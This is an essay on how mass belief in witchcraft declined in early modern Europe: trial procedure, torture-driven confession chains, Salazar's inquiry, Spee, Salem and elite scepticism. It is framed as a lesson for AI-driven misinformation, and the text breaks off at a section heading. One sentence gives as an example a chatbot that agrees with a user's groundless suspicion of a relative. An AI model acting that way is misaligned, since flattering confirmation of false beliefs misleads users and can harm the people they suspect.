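# How Past Societies Abandoned Mass False Beliefs, and What That Implies for AI-Driven Misinformation

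## Belief in witchcraft and the three ways it can end

Witchcraft is the supposed power of certain people to harm others deliberately by supernatural means. Nearly every culture has had some version of this belief. In Europe witchcraft was also a crime, and courts there executed tens of thousands of people for it between about 1450 and 1750. A few of the accused may well have tried to harm others this way, but none could have succeeded, because magic does not work.

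Then the trials dwindled and stopped, and most Europeans today would find the charge absurd. Witchcraft is therefore a useful example of a mass false belief, which is a false factual belief that a large part of a society holds and that people there treat as ordinary knowledge. This definition excludes the false beliefs that plenty of people hold today but their neighbours consider eccentric. A Rhineland farmer of 1600 who blamed a hailstorm on a witch, by contrast, could usually expect the neighbours, and often the preacher and the magistrate, to take the accusation seriously.

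### Harmful magic and the Devil's sect

The word "witchcraft" covered two rather different beliefs. Villagers feared harmful magic, which early modern courts called *maleficium*, and accused neighbours of using it to cause their misfortunes. In 15 Minute History's *Witch Hunting in Early Modern Europe*, a podcast interview, the historian Brian Levack lists the usual complaints: disease, injury or death among people or livestock, a man's impotence, and occasionally a disaster that hit everyone, such as a hailstorm that destroyed the crops.

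Learned people believed a broader theory, which historians call diabolism, that witches worshipped the Devil, made pacts with him and met in secret as a conspiracy. At these night meetings, called sabbaths, witches supposedly trampled on the cross, danced naked, and killed and ate unbaptised children. Writers on demonology set out the theory and told judges how to find and convict witches.

Rita Voltmer's encyclopedia entry *Witch Hunts* dates the theory to the 1430s. The people who developed it drew on confessions that inquisitors extracted from heretics, hostile fantasies about Jews (an early name for the sabbath was "synagogue"), and old stories of night flight and shape-changing. The Dominican friar Johannes Nider wrote a systematic summary in 1437 and 1438, after attending the Council of Basel. The idea spread from this church assembly to much of Europe's educated class. Printed books,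 including the handbook *Malleus Maleficarum*, then brought it to universities and courtrooms, and preachers brought it to people who did not know Latin.

Levack says that the villagers who made the accusations were concerned almost entirely with the harm they blamed on witches. The Devil-worship was usually added by judges, who had studied at a university or read the treatises. A village sorceress can work alone, but a sect has other members, so a judge who believes in the sect has a reason to ask for their names, under torture if the law allows it, and one arrest leads to several more. Voltmer thinks mass persecution was almost impossible where belief in the sabbath stayed weak, as it did for a long time in northern Europe, because interrogators had no reason to demand the names of accomplices.

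Historians differ over how much of the theologians' ideas about witchcraft ordinary people absorbed. Voltmer describes sermons that taught villagers about the new sect and stirred them to demand trials. But de Blécourt and Davies (2004), in *Witchcraft Continued*, think the general population hardly absorbed the theologians' interpretation. If they are right, the mass false belief was the fear of harmful magic, and diabolism was an ordinary belief among the much smaller class that ran the courts.

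### What the medieval Church had taught

Educated Europeans had not always thought this way. The best-known evidence is the *Canon Episcopi*, a passage of church law that first appears in a collection compiled in about 906 by Regino, a former abbot of Prüm. It concerns women who believed that they rode out at night on beasts with the goddess Diana and a great crowd of women. According to the translation in the University of Oregon's *Traces of Non-Christian Religious Practice in Medieval Pentitentials*, the ride happens in dreams sent by the Devil, and priests must preach that it is "in every way false". The canon also holds that anyone who thinks a creature can turn into another species, except by God's act, is an infidel.

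About a century later Burchard, the bishop of Worms, repeated the passage in a list of questions for confessors. He set penances for beliefs as well as deeds. A Christian who had believed that enchanters could raise storms, or that a woman's spells could turn love into hatred, had to do penance for a year on the appointed fast days.

Churchmen dismissed the night ride and much else as delusion, but they still regarded magic as something people practised and had to stop. The canon opens by telling bishops to root sorcery and *maleficium* out of their districts, and Burchard set two years' penance for herdsmen who tied knots and muttered spells to protect their own animals and destroy someone else's. The economists Leeson and Russ (2017) therefore overstate the case in *Witch Trials* when they write that between 900 and 1400 Christian authorities would not even admit that witches existed.

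The historian Chris Halsted argues in Contingent Magazine that Regino's original text neither calls the women witches nor says that they fly. He also doubts that Regino, an abbot who had spent nearly all his life in a monastery, knew much about what country women believed, so the canon is better evidence of what a churchman thought than of popular religion.

Leeson and Russ pick out the main steps in the change that followed. In 1258 Pope Alexander IV was still trying to prevent prosecutions for witchcraft. In 1398 scholars at the University of Paris declared that witchcraft came from contracts with Satan, and in 1484 Pope Innocent VIII authorised violence against witches. By 1550 the old position had disappeared. Learned belief in the witches' conspiracy thus rose before it fell, and it rose among some of the best-educated people in Europe, even though they had access to an older learned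 tradition that explained the night gatherings as dreams.

### The scale and timing of the trials

By the usual estimate, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about 45,000. Levack puts the number tried at 100,000, with about half executed. Leeson and Russ give 100,000 to 110,000 as the historians' consensus, with the same proportion executed, and Voltmer estimates 30,000 to 60,000 executions. The range is wide because so many records are missing. These figures exclude the many killings outside the law. In the French Ardennes, for example, people murdered hundreds of reputed or released witches in the seventeenth century. Historians have long since refuted the claim of nine million deaths.

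About 80 per cent of the accused were women, according to Levack, though the share varied a lot by place. In Iceland more than 90 per cent were men.

The earliest recorded hunts, some with over a hundred executions, took place near Lake Geneva around 1430. Hunting declined after 1520 or 1530 and increased again after 1560. Leeson and Russ place 60 per cent of the prosecutions between 1560 and 1630, and Voltmer dates the worst hunts to 1580–1650, so a peak from about 1560 to 1650 covers both periods.

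Witch hunts were spread unevenly across Europe, with more than half of the prosecutions taking place within 300 miles of Strasbourg. Germany probably executed nearly 25,000 people. France, with a population of 16 to 20 million, legally executed fewer than 500, and the Portuguese Inquisition executed perhaps ten. Any explanation of the hunts has to account for the fact that people in Portugal also believed in harmful magic.

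Official witch-hunting had all but ended in western Europe by 1700, according to Simon Lemieux's *Witch-Hunting in Early Modern Europe*. But Poland's hunts continued into the middle of the eighteenth century, the Habsburg ruler Maria Theresa effectively banned trials only after 1750, and Europe's last legal execution for witchcraft took place in the Swiss canton of Glarus in 1782.

### Courts, the educated and everyone else

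In Europe, courts stopped convicting people of witchcraft, educated people stopped believing in it, and ordinary people stopped, or mostly stopped, believing in it too. These changes happened at different times, though popular accounts tend to treat them as one. England is a good example.

Prosecutions ended first. The UK Parliament's *Witchcraft* dates the last known execution in England to 1685 and the last trials to 1717. A jury convicted Jane Wenham in 1712, but a royal pardon saved her from hanging, as Jan Machielsen recounts in *The War on Witchcraft*. In 1736 Parliament repealed the witchcraft laws and made it an offence to *claim* magical powers instead.

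Levack thinks most of the judges still believed in witches. The lawyers who did most to end the trials across Europe generally still thought witchcraft was possible, but they had realized that nobody could prove it in court and that innocent people had died on bad evidence. So a society's institutions can stop acting on a false belief while the people who run them still hold it.

Elite scepticism, meaning disbelief in witchcraft among judges, clergy and the educated, overlapped with this but developed at a different pace. The historian Michael Hunter places the change in Britain between 1650 and 1750, according to a review of his book *The Decline of Magic* in Reviews in History. When the repeal bill came before the Commons in 1736, members laughed. In 1768 John Wesley, the founder of Methodism and a learned man who still believed in witches, complained in his diary that most of Europe's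 men of learning had dismissed them as old wives' fables.

Popular belief lasted far longer, and Owen Davies argues in *Witchcraft* that it remained widespread in Britain through the nineteenth century. In 1827 a mob in Llanfoist, Wales, mauled a 90-year-old woman they believed was a witch. Nearly a hundred people, including a general, signed a petition asking the court to be lenient with the mob.

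That case comes from *Cursed Britain* (Young, 2020), a review of Thomas Waters's book of the same name. Waters collected 462 newspaper reports of separate "outbreaks of witchcraft" in Britain between 1860 and 1899, and concludes that witchcraft went from majority belief to fringe belief only in the early to mid twentieth century. Young interprets the same reports differently, treating witchcraft as a majority belief where a community acted together against a supposed witch and as a fringe belief where a person did so without support. By that test, witchcraft had become an eccentricity in most British communities by the late nineteenth century. This seems a good test because it shows whether people treated the belief as ordinary knowledge, which a count of believers would not. Even on Young's dating, popular belief in England outlived the last execution by about two hundred years.

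De Blécourt and Davies are not sure that "decline" is the right word for what happened to belief in witchcraft. They suggest that belief fluctuated after the trials, much as prosecutions had during them, and see no reason to suppose a steady fall. In parts of twentieth-century France and Germany, people began to explain misfortune by witchcraft where they had apparently not done so before.

These disagreements are hard to settle because the evidence for each ending is of a different kind. Courts left dated verdicts, though many have been lost. A surviving acquittal shows that a court cleared someone on a particular date, but not whether the judge believed in witches.

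Historians study what educated people believed through books, letters and diaries, which can overstate or understate belief in witchcraft. During the hunts, censorship gave supporters of the trials a near-monopoly on publishing, so Voltmer thinks that some people who denied witchcraft altogether almost never said so in public. Later, sceptics had an incentive to understate the belief. Francis Hutchinson, the clergyman whose 1718 history of English witchcraft became a standard sceptical work, presented witch-hunting as a thing of the past only six years after Wenham's conviction. Machielsen argues that sceptics like Hutchinson were trying to push witchcraft into the past by describing it as already there. Some Victorian authors likewise declared the belief dead in the 1850s and 1860s.

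Outsiders wrote most of the evidence about ordinary believers, above all in newspaper reports of violence. De Blécourt and Davies call such cases the tips of an iceberg. A family that suspected a neighbour and quietly hung up a charm left no record, so a fall in reports may mean fewer believers, fewer assaults, or less interest from editors.

### Why people look to this history now

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. AI-driven misinformation consists of false claims that AI systems produce, spread, tailor to a person or confirm in conversation. Examples include a fabricated news photograph and a chatbot that agrees with a user's groundless suspicion of a relative. The witch trials interest people who worry about this because they seem to be a case of mass false belief with a known and happy ending. The US Supreme Court justice Louis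 Brandeis drew that lesson in 1927, writing that "men feared witches and burnt women" and that free speech exists to release people from such fears. Machielsen (2021), in *Bad Reasons*, points out that the chronology doesn't fit this lesson. Sceptics had made their arguments all along, and for a long time their opponents refuted them easily. The history also offers a gloomier lesson, because the printing press, the new information technology of its day, helped to spread the theory of the witches' conspiracy. Whether the story is comforting or alarming depends on which ending is meant, and on whether anything similar could happen to a false belief that AI systems keep supplying.

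No single kind of evidence can show how belief in witchcraft ended. Court records can show what judges accepted as proof and when they stopped accepting it. Trial statistics from many towns can show whether witch-hunting followed the printing of demonologies, religious rivalry or weak government. But towns that shared one of these conditions often shared others, and a town whose archives were lost can look as if it had few trials. Short-lived modern scares are easier to follow from start to finish because the people involved left dated statements, but a scare that collapsed within a few years may have little in common with a belief that lasted for centuries.

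Researchers can question living believers in places where people still fear witches, which is impossible for Bamberg in 1628, but those societies differ from early modern Germany. Mathematical models are of more limited use. They can show that a group of reasonable people *could* get stuck on a false belief under stated assumptions, but not whether any real group did so for that reason.

The evidence about AI has a different weakness. Observations of AI systems in use record real events but usually lack a comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise. Experiments have one, but those on persuasion typically measure people's opinions over minutes, weeks or at most months, whereas the fear of witches took generations to fade.

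## Court records: how witchcraft became impossible to prove

In sixteenth-century France and Germany, a judge could not lawfully execute anyone on suspicion, however strong. The judge needed full proof, which meant two eyewitnesses or the defendant's confession. Historians call this system Roman-canon law because medieval jurists built it from Roman law and the law of the Church. It replaced trial by ordeal, and a procedure in which a private accuser brought the case and risked punishment if it failed. Magistrates could now open an investigation themselves, based on a rumour alone. Hannam, in *The Decline of Witch Trials in Europe*, considers this a huge improvement, provided that the magistrate was fair and competent.

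Witchcraft was very hard to prove under these rules. The big hunts happened where judges set the rules aside, and convictions dwindled where higher courts insisted on them again.

### Two eyewitnesses or a confession

In the German lands, the standard rules came from the Carolina, the criminal code that Emperor Charles V issued in 1532. e-archiv.li's *Peinliche Halsgerichtsordnung Kaiser Karls V* reproduces it in the original German. Under Article 22, a judge with good grounds for suspicion could order torture, but could pass sentence only on a confession or proof. Article 67 defined proof as at least two or three credible witnesses who spoke from their own knowledge, and Article 65 ruled out hearsay.

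Few crimes are committed in front of two witnesses, so courts depended heavily on confessions, and on torture to get them. The drafters evidently knew that people in pain will say whatever stops it, because many of the articles on torture are meant to separate true confessions from false ones. A judge could order torture only if two good witnesses vouched for solid signs of guilt. One good witness to the crime itself, which counted as half a proof, was also enough. The judge had to ask whether the prisoner had an alibi. Nobody was to tell the prisoner the details of the crime, and the clerk could write down only what the prisoner said after the torture had stopped. The court then had to ask for details that no innocent person could know, and send someone to check them. A day or more later, the clerk read the confession back to the prisoner in another room and asked whether it was true. If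 the judge had ordered torture without the required evidence, the confession was invalid and the judge owed the victim compensation.

The same rules applied to sorcery. For example, a court could torture someone who had threatened to bewitch a neighbour if the neighbour then came to harm and the suspect already had a reputation for sorcery. It could not arrest anyone on the word of a fortune-teller. Prisoners who confessed had to explain what words or objects they had used, and if they mentioned burying something, the court had to look for it.

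The code also let judges torture prisoners again for taking back a confession, as long as the original suspicion stood, and Article 58 left the severity and frequency of torture to the discretion of a good and reasonable judge. In France, the Ordinance of Villers-Cotterêts of 1539 also limited torture, according to the economists Johnson and Koyama (2014) in *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France*. They think witchcraft cases would have been infrequent if judges had kept to such rules.

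Witchcraft was hard to prove because it left little evidence that could confirm a confession. A burglar could tell the court where to find the stolen silver, but when a woman confessed to killing a neighbour's cow by magic, her description of the cow proved nothing because everyone in the village could describe it. Nobody could see a spell work, and the only witnesses to a sabbath were other supposed witches.

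### The exceptional crime

Writers on demonology classed witchcraft as an exceptional crime (*crimen exceptum*), one so grave and so hidden that a judge could set aside the ordinary rules of proof. The Carolina's articles on sorcery contain no such exemption.

Johnson and Koyama quote two of the men who argued for relaxing the usual procedure in witch trials. Jean Bodin, a French jurist and one of the leading political thinkers of the age, wrote that the evidence was so obscure that under regular procedure "not one of a million witches would be accused and punished". Henri Boguet, a judge in Franche-Comté, argued that witches did enormous harm and always did it secretly, usually at night, so theirs was "a crime apart" and a court could not strictly observe the usual formalities. He would send a suspect to prison on the word of a single accomplice, citing Peter Binsfeld, an assistant bishop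 in Trier, who had written that hardly one witch in a hundred accused anybody falsely.

Bodin's argument assumes that there were many witches. If there were, a procedure that convicted almost none must have been faulty, but if there were few or none, it was working as it should. Binsfeld's figure has a related flaw, because the usual way to find out whether an accusation was false was to arrest and torture the person it named.

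Once judges accepted the exception, courts abandoned the safeguards one after another. Pierre de Lancre, who tried witches in the French Basque country in 1609, relied on statements from children as young as six, whom an ordinary criminal court would not have heard. He argued that ignoring them would be very dangerous for the republic. Legislators also weakened the safeguards. Earlier German law had generally required proof that a witch had harmed someone, but a Saxon law of 1572, summarised by German History in Documents and Images, ordered death for anyone who made a pact with the Devil, whether or not a court could prove any injury.

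Local magistrates took up these ideas more readily than senior judges. The historian Alfred Soman, whom Johnson and Koyama quote, thinks demonology appealed to junior magistrates because it let them prosecute witches cheaply. These magistrates also lived among the people demanding the trials.

### How one arrest led to many

The most detailed contemporary account of what happened next is the *Cautio Criminalis*, an attack on the witch courts that the German Jesuit Friedrich Spee published anonymously in 1631. The passages translated as *A Skeptic Looks at Witch Hunting* follow an imaginary poor woman called Gaia through the courts.

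People blame witches for their misfortunes, demand trials, and treat any delay by the judges as suspicious. Rumour settles on a woman, Gaia. If she has led a bad life, that counts as evidence against her, but so does a good life, because witches try to appear virtuous. If she is frightened when officers arrest her, her fear is taken as a sign of a guilty conscience, and if she is calm, that is said to be how witches behave. She gets no lawyer because the crime is considered exceptional, and anyone who speaks up for her becomes a suspect.

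Then the court tortures Gaia. According to Spee, judges considered the first degree of torture so mild that they reported confessions under it as given "without torture". If she says nothing, they torture her two, three or four times and say a spell is keeping her silent. Spee advises her to plead guilty on the first day, so that she dies without being tortured first.

The questions supply the content of her confession. Interrogators asked about pacts and sabbaths, and Spee says that some asked about particular people by name. Under Article 31 of the Carolina, a court was not supposed to treat an accomplice's accusation as grounds for suspicion if the questioner had suggested the name. English records help show how much the questioning mattered. Hannam notes that the Devil hardly appears in witness statements to the Essex courts, where interrogators did not use torture, but is prominent in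 confessions made under torture elsewhere. Judges there took their questions from handbooks, so the confessions agreed with the handbooks and then became material for new ones. Nicolas Rémy, a judge in Lorraine, boasted that his treatise drew on about nine hundred executions.

Finally, the court assumes that a witch has accomplices, so Gaia must name some. Spee says that prisoners tried to do as little harm as possible and first named women who had already been burned. If the torturer pressed them, they named people with a bad reputation or people whose names had leaked from earlier interrogations. Several prisoners therefore often named the same woman, and courts took the agreement as confirmation. Spee replied that combining worthless statements does not make them valuable, since the prisoners were all repeating the same rumour. If a woman ran away after learning that she had been named,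 courts took it as proof of her guilt, and if she stayed at home, they took it as proof that the Devil was holding her there.

This is a feedback loop, a process in which acting on a belief produces new apparent evidence for it. A simple calculation shows why it could run out of control, and why a modest change in procedure could stop it. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that everyone who confesses names five other people, that the court arrests 40 per cent of them, and that 80 per cent of those arrested confess. Then each confession produces

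5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.6

new ones. A single confession leads to 1.6, then 2.56, and after ten rounds the latest batch alone contains about 110 confessions, with a total of about 290. Now suppose that the court restricts torture and only 20 per cent confess. Each confession produces 5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4 new ones, so a hunt that begins with ten confessions adds about seven more and dies out.

In this example, the hunt can shrink without anyone changing their mind about witches. It shrinks whenever each confession leads to fewer than one other on average, which happens if under half of those arrested confess. Judges could get the same result without changing their use of torture. If they stopped relying on accomplices' testimony and arrested only 10 per cent of the people named, each confession would again lead to an average of 0.4 others.

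Real hunts were messier, since prisoners named the dead or all named the same few neighbours, and a village had a limited number of people to accuse. Spee still saw that the judges would have to stop or burn everyone, including their own families and the people who had called loudest for the burnings.

England offers a rough check on the role of torture, because its courts did not normally use it in witchcraft cases and tried comparatively few witches. The closest England came to a continental hunt was in East Anglia in the 1640s, when civil war had broken down central control and the witch-hunter Matthew Hopkins kept suspects awake and pricked their skin for the Devil's mark. England also had juries and a weaker belief in the sabbath, so torture can't explain the whole difference.

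### The Parlement of Paris

The Parlement of Paris was the court of appeal for a large part of France, and witchcraft convictions from the lower courts went to it automatically. According to Hannam, Soman found in its records that the Parlement confirmed far fewer death sentences for witchcraft after about 1610, and that the number of cases reaching it dropped just as steeply after about 1630.

Convictions fell about twenty years before cases did. Local judges and villagers may have given up on prosecutions that Paris would overturn. Fewer defendants choosing to appeal cannot explain the drop in cases, because appeal was compulsory. But local courts could have disobeyed, and villagers could have dealt with suspects themselves.

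Hannam thinks the Parisian judges kept torture within the legal limits and examined the evidence more calmly because they were far from the panic. They were not applying a new philosophy. They went on confirming some death sentences, which is hard to explain if they thought witchcraft impossible.

Johnson and Koyama suggest another reason why senior courts were stricter. News of a trial in one town frightened people in the next, who then demanded trials of their own. A central court had to deal with panic across the whole region, while a local court had no reason to worry about other towns. Trials were also expensive. Two in the 1650s cost more than 430 francs each, mostly in fees to the many people who took part.

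Other experts could have the same effect as appeal judges. Geneva's courts accepted the Devil's mark, a spot where the Devil had supposedly touched a witch's body, as evidence and sent surgeons to look for it. The surgeons had seen many moles and boils on respectable patients and refused to say whether any particular mark was diabolical. Geneva executed only one witch after 1625.

### Salazar's 1,802 cases

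By 1526, the Spanish Inquisition had strict rules for witchcraft cases. Inquisitors could not arrest anyone solely on the word of other witches, and had to ask the rest of the household whether the suspect had really been out on the night of the sabbath (Henningsen 2020, in *Enciclopedia de la brujería*). For most of the century, they burned no witches in the Basque country.

The exception began in December 1608, when a young woman returned from France to Zugarramurdi, a village in the Pyrenees, and said she had seen some of the neighbours at a sabbath. Within weeks a number of villagers had confessed in church and asked forgiveness, and Henningsen thinks the matter would have ended there if nobody had told the Inquisition. Instead the inquisitors at Logroño tried a series of suspects, and in November 1610 they sentenced 31 people before a crowd of 30,000. Eleven who would not confess were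 burned, five of them in effigy because they had already died in prison. The inquisitors spared those who had confessed.

A guard had overheard a conversation between two prisoners, both of whom survived. María Chipía told her niece that she could not confess because she was not a witch and knew no one who was. The niece answered that her aunt would never get out unless she confessed, even falsely, as the niece had done.

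The sentences and a preaching campaign spread the fear. In one group of border towns, nobody came forward in response to the Inquisition's edicts until priests described the sect's rituals in full detail from the pulpit. Then the confessions started. Children dreamed that witches carried them to sabbaths at night. In the village of Aranaz, the children blamed a shepherd. When the Inquisition took him away, they said a woman of sixty was carrying them, and after her arrest they accused another woman. By March 1611 the Inquisition had the names of 1,946 people who had confessed or were under suspicion.

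Its governing council in Madrid, the Suprema, now offered an amnesty and sent the most junior of the three Logroño inquisitors, Alonso de Salazar Frías, to receive confessions and look for evidence that the sect existed. Salazar travelled from 22 May 1611 to 10 January 1612 and dealt with 1,802 cases. Of these, according to Homza's *Village Infernos and Witches' Advocates*, he absolved 1,384 children (girls under twelve and boys under fourteen) as a precaution and reconciled 290 people to the Church for the heresy of witchcraft. Another 41 adults were under only light suspicion, six said they had relapsed, and 81 took back earlier confessions.

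Salazar also tested what people said. He had thirty-six witches questioned separately about where nine sabbaths had taken place, and they contradicted each other or themselves about all nine. Boys described a great sabbath at a spot where his two secretaries had been that night and seen nothing. People handed in some twenty pots of the ointments and powders that witches supposedly used for flying and killing. Physicians and apothecaries tried the contents on animals, which came to no harm. Salazar found that relatives and local officials had forced confessions with threats, and in one case with burning coals.

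Salazar reported to the Suprema in March 1612 that there was no evidence of a single act of witchcraft. He blamed the scare on the Logroño sentences, the edicts and the preaching, because "there were neither witches nor bewitched until they were talked and written about". The other two inquisitors were furious, and the argument lasted until the Suprema called Salazar to Madrid in 1614 to help write new instructions. Inquisitors now had to check every alleged crime against outside evidence, record any violence behind a confession, and let people withdraw what they had said without punishment. Preachers were to explain that bad weather and illness happen everywhere. The Suprema also cleared the people the court had sentenced in 1610, including the dead.

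The Spanish Inquisition burned no more witches after that. But Henningsen notes that the region was already calm by August 1614, so the instructions prevented later hunts rather than ending this one. They also did not bind other courts. Magistrates in Pancorbo burned five people for witchcraft in 1621. Local courts in Catalonia were entering their worst years of witch-hunting, and the historian Joan Reglà put the victims there at 400 between 1618 and 1622.

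Homza went through court and notarial records in Pamplona that earlier scholars had not used, and found that accused witches were suing their accusers in the royal and bishop's courts, and winning, while the inquisitors were still arguing. Officials of all three court systems cooperated to undo the damage. Homza disagrees with older accounts that present Salazar as a lone rationalist ahead of his time. According to Homza, he came to doubt whether the Inquisition had enough proof against its suspects, but never doubted that witchcraft was possible in theory.

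### Spee on how anyone knew

Spee questioned his opponents' certainty that Germany was full of witches, which rested on accusations made by convicted witches. Binsfeld defended using these accusations because, he argued, courts had no other way to root out witches, and above all their leaders. Spee answered that a priest who can find only vinegar may not use it instead of wine at Mass. Likewise, he argued, courts with no reliable way to detect witches should leave undetected witches alone.

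Others argued that the accusers must have been telling the truth because the people they named usually confessed too. Spee suggested that they try the rack for seven or eight minutes before relying on that argument. In his book he also asked what to make of a Catholic priest who denied everything through as many as four rounds of torture, and whom the court burned alive as "obstinate". The Carolina required a confession or witnesses for a conviction, and by Spee's account the court had only the accusations.

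Spee's *Cautio Criminalis* opens by affirming that witches exist. But Spee thought they were rare, and he believed the Devil could make an innocent woman seem to be at a sabbath, so even a real witch who sincerely wanted to tell the truth might accuse the wrong person.

Gaia is a composite character, and Spee, who was campaigning against the trials, gives few dates or numbers. But the conversation in the Logroño prison, which comes from another country and a different kind of source, fits his account of the courts. The effect of Spee's book is harder to judge. Mass trials became much rarer in Germany after the 1630s, but war was disrupting the courts at the same time.

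### Salem and spectral evidence

The 1692 witch hunt in Salem, Massachusetts, took place under English law, without the rack or a requirement of full proof. More than 150 people were accused. A special court hanged nineteen, and another man died when officers piled stones on him to make him enter a plea. The court relied heavily on spectral evidence, which is testimony that the accused's spirit or image appeared to the witness and did harm. Others in the room could not see the image, so they could not contradict the witness.

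Confessions multiplied without torture because the judges spared people who confessed and hanged those who insisted on their innocence. About fifty people confessed. The Logroño inquisitors had given their prisoners much the same choice. In the arithmetic above, a promise of mercy can raise the confession rate as effectively as torture.

The dispute over spectral evidence was theological. The chief judge, William Stoughton, held that the Devil could imitate only people who had agreed to it, so a witness who saw a woman's spectre had identified a witch. Increase Mather, the colony's most prominent minister, argued in *Cases of Conscience Concerning Evil Spirits* (1692) that the Devil could take the shape of an innocent person, and that it was better for ten suspected witches to escape than for one innocent person to be condemned. Governor William Phips closed the special court in October.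 A new court began work in January 1693. Stoughton still presided, but the court no longer accepted spectral evidence. Juries convicted only three more people, and Phips reprieved them.

Mather believed in witches and wrote that he would have convicted George Burroughs, whom the special court had hanged. Mather, Spee and Salazar all argued against the evidence on the grounds that the Devil could deceive people. Demonology itself taught this, so a learned Christian could reject testimony about spectres and sabbaths without giving up any demonological doctrine.

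### Repeal, and what the records leave out

Governments generally abolished the crime of witchcraft after the courts had stopped punishing it. Following a poisoning scandal, Louis XIV ended witchcraft prosecutions in France with an edict in 1682, more than half a century after the number of cases reaching the Parlement of Paris had collapsed. The edict mattered more elsewhere in France, since the Parlement of Rouen was still condemning witches in 1670, when the king stepped in to save them. Britain's repeal is dated 1735 in some lists and 1736 in others because the legal year then began on 25 March. By that time England had not hanged a witch for about fifty years, though Hannam dates Scotland's last execution to 1722. Poland abolished the crime in 1776. Most states abolished torture too late for its abolition to explain the fall in convictions.

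Repeal shows that legislators no longer thought the old law worth keeping. Acquittals are weaker evidence of what judges believed, since a judge who cleared a suspect for lack of proof may still have believed in witches. Lawyers' silence in court is also weak evidence that they agreed, since those who objected risked being called patrons of witches. When accusations stopped, villagers may have lost their fear, or they may have learned that going to court was a waste of money.

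Confessions are the most misleading records, because people can confess in the same words while believing very different things. María Chipía's niece confessed to a crime she knew she had not committed. But María de Echaverria, a woman of eighty who came to Salazar, wept as she explained that witches carried her to the sabbath every night, including the night before, against her will. Her daughter slept in the same bed and had never noticed her leave. The friars who heard her agreed that she had been dreaming, but she was certain that it was real.

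## Why the educated stopped believing, according to their own writings

Salazar and Spee doubted the evidence against accused witches, but not that witches could exist. By the middle of the eighteenth century, most educated people in western Europe found the idea of witchcraft laughable. Historians who have searched these people's books, letters and diaries have had surprising trouble finding the argument that changed their minds.

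In his 1865 history of rationalism in Europe, the Irish historian William Lecky distinguished two ways in which an opinion can come to seem absurd. Sometimes a controversy settles the matter. Most people who would laugh at a man for denying that the earth moves could not prove that it does, but they know that astronomers once argued the question out. In other cases habits of thought shift, and people drop an opinion that nobody has refuted. Lecky thought belief in witches had ended in the second way. Educated people of his day had not examined the evidence for witchcraft, because they thought the stories too silly.

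The new arguments he found from the period when belief collapsed were far too weak to explain the change. Sceptics argued that people under torture confess to anything, that some accusers were frauds, and that others bore grudges, but anyone could have said so in the Middle Ages. They did make one discovery, that the Hebrew word for "witch" in the biblical law might mean "poisoner", but it did not explain away the Bible's other stories of witches and demons, or the records of thousands of trials. Advances in medicine came too late to be the cause. Lecky gave most of the credit for the modern understanding of madness to the French physician Philippe Pinel, who wrote long after educated people had stopped believing.

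The evidence for witchcraft was enormous. Lecky thought that a hundredth of it would have convinced everybody if they had already considered witchcraft likely. How likely they considered it depended on how vividly they believed in evil spirits. Lecky used no figures, but invented ones can illustrate his point. Suppose a certain kind of testimony is twenty times as likely to be given against a real witch as against an innocent woman. A judge who starts by thinking there is a one in ten chance that the defendant is a witch will put the chance at about 69 per cent after hearing it. A judge who starts at one in ten thousand will put it at 0.2 per cent, and both will have reasoned correctly. The sceptics' arguments could therefore seem feeble at first and obvious a century later without changing, because their readers had moved from the first judge's starting point to the second's.

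From about 1610, the Parlement of Paris confirmed far fewer death sentences for witchcraft, though its judges evidently still thought it possible. Lecky was therefore too confident that accusations stopped because people had become sceptical.

### Old arguments, new readers

The physician Johann Weyer published the best-known early attack on witch-hunting in 1563. He thought judges were condemning ignorant and deluded old women, though he accepted that a pact with the Devil was possible. Jean Bodin, who wanted courts to relax the rules of proof in witch trials, wrote a rebuttal, and other opponents blamed such critics for the spread of witchcraft. Attfield (1984), in *Balthasar Bekker and the Decline of the Witch-Craze*, reports the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper's view that the case against the trials did not change after Weyer.

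Reginald Scot's *The Discoverie of Witchcraft* (1584) was more radical and much ruder. Scot asked why the Devil would need "a toothless, old, impotent, and unwieldy woman" to fly through the air for him. Trevor-Roper thought Scot objected only that judges picked the wrong people. Keith Thomas, whose view Attfield prefers, thought Scot denied that anyone made a pact with the Devil and counted only poisoners and swindlers as "witches". Thomas also believed the book influenced English magistrates and clergy, but Machielsen doubts it found many receptive readers at first, since it was not reprinted until the 1650s. The title page of the 1665 edition recommended it to judges, justices and jurors before they sentenced "Poor, Miserable and Ignorant People".

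The Dutch Calvinist minister Balthasar Bekker made a new argument in *The World Bewitched*, which he began to publish in the early 1690s, by applying the philosophy of René Descartes to the Devil. He argued that a spirit cannot move matter without a body and that the Devil has none, so anything people blame on the Devil either has an ordinary physical cause or did not happen. He added that a Devil with independent power would be a second god, so people who feared the Devil were heretics. He also boasted that the Devil had failed to sink his ship despite having every chance to do so.

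Dutch readers bought four thousand copies of the first two volumes of Bekker's book within two months. Opponents replied with many pamphlets, and Bekker lost his post as a minister. Trevor-Roper thought Bekker's fame abroad was largely a myth, because nearly all the replies in the standard bibliography are in Dutch. But Attfield found a German monograph of 1721 that listed refutations from Wittenberg, Dresden, Hamburg, Danzig and Jena, in a part of Europe where courts were still burning witches. These refutations show that Bekker alarmed people, but they are not evidence that he persuaded them.

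Francis Hutchinson's *Historical Essay Concerning Witchcraft* (1718) was much more successful with a far more modest argument. Hutchinson collected old cases of fraud, deception and mental illness, arranged many of them in a chronological table, and avoided arguing about the spirit world. He steered between atheism and credulity, as King James VI of Scotland had claimed to do in 1597 in a book defending witch trials. Machielsen's *The War on Witchcraft* recounts that Hutchinson was privately willing to reconsider if events proved him wrong. Hutchinson, whose arguments were old, later became a bishop, while the sceptic with a new argument lost his job, so novelty can't have been what readers wanted.

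The scientists of the day did little to end belief in witches either. Joseph Glanvill, a clergyman and fellow of the Royal Society, England's new society for experimental science, spent years collecting reports of witches and hauntings. The philosopher Henry More and the chemist Robert Boyle supported him. They had a religious motive, since proving that spirits existed would have refuted the atheists. Other members, notably Robert Hooke and Henry Oldenburg, were sceptical, and the Society as a body said almost nothing on the subject. Still, in the next century the scholar Richard Bentley credited the Royal Society and the College of Physicians with the disappearance of "stories of Sorceries". According to a discussion in Reviews in History of the historian Michael Hunter's *The Decline of Magic* (2020), this account was attractive because it let respectable people disbelieve in witches without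 owing anything to freethinkers, who rejected the Church's authority in matters of religion.

### What people would say in print

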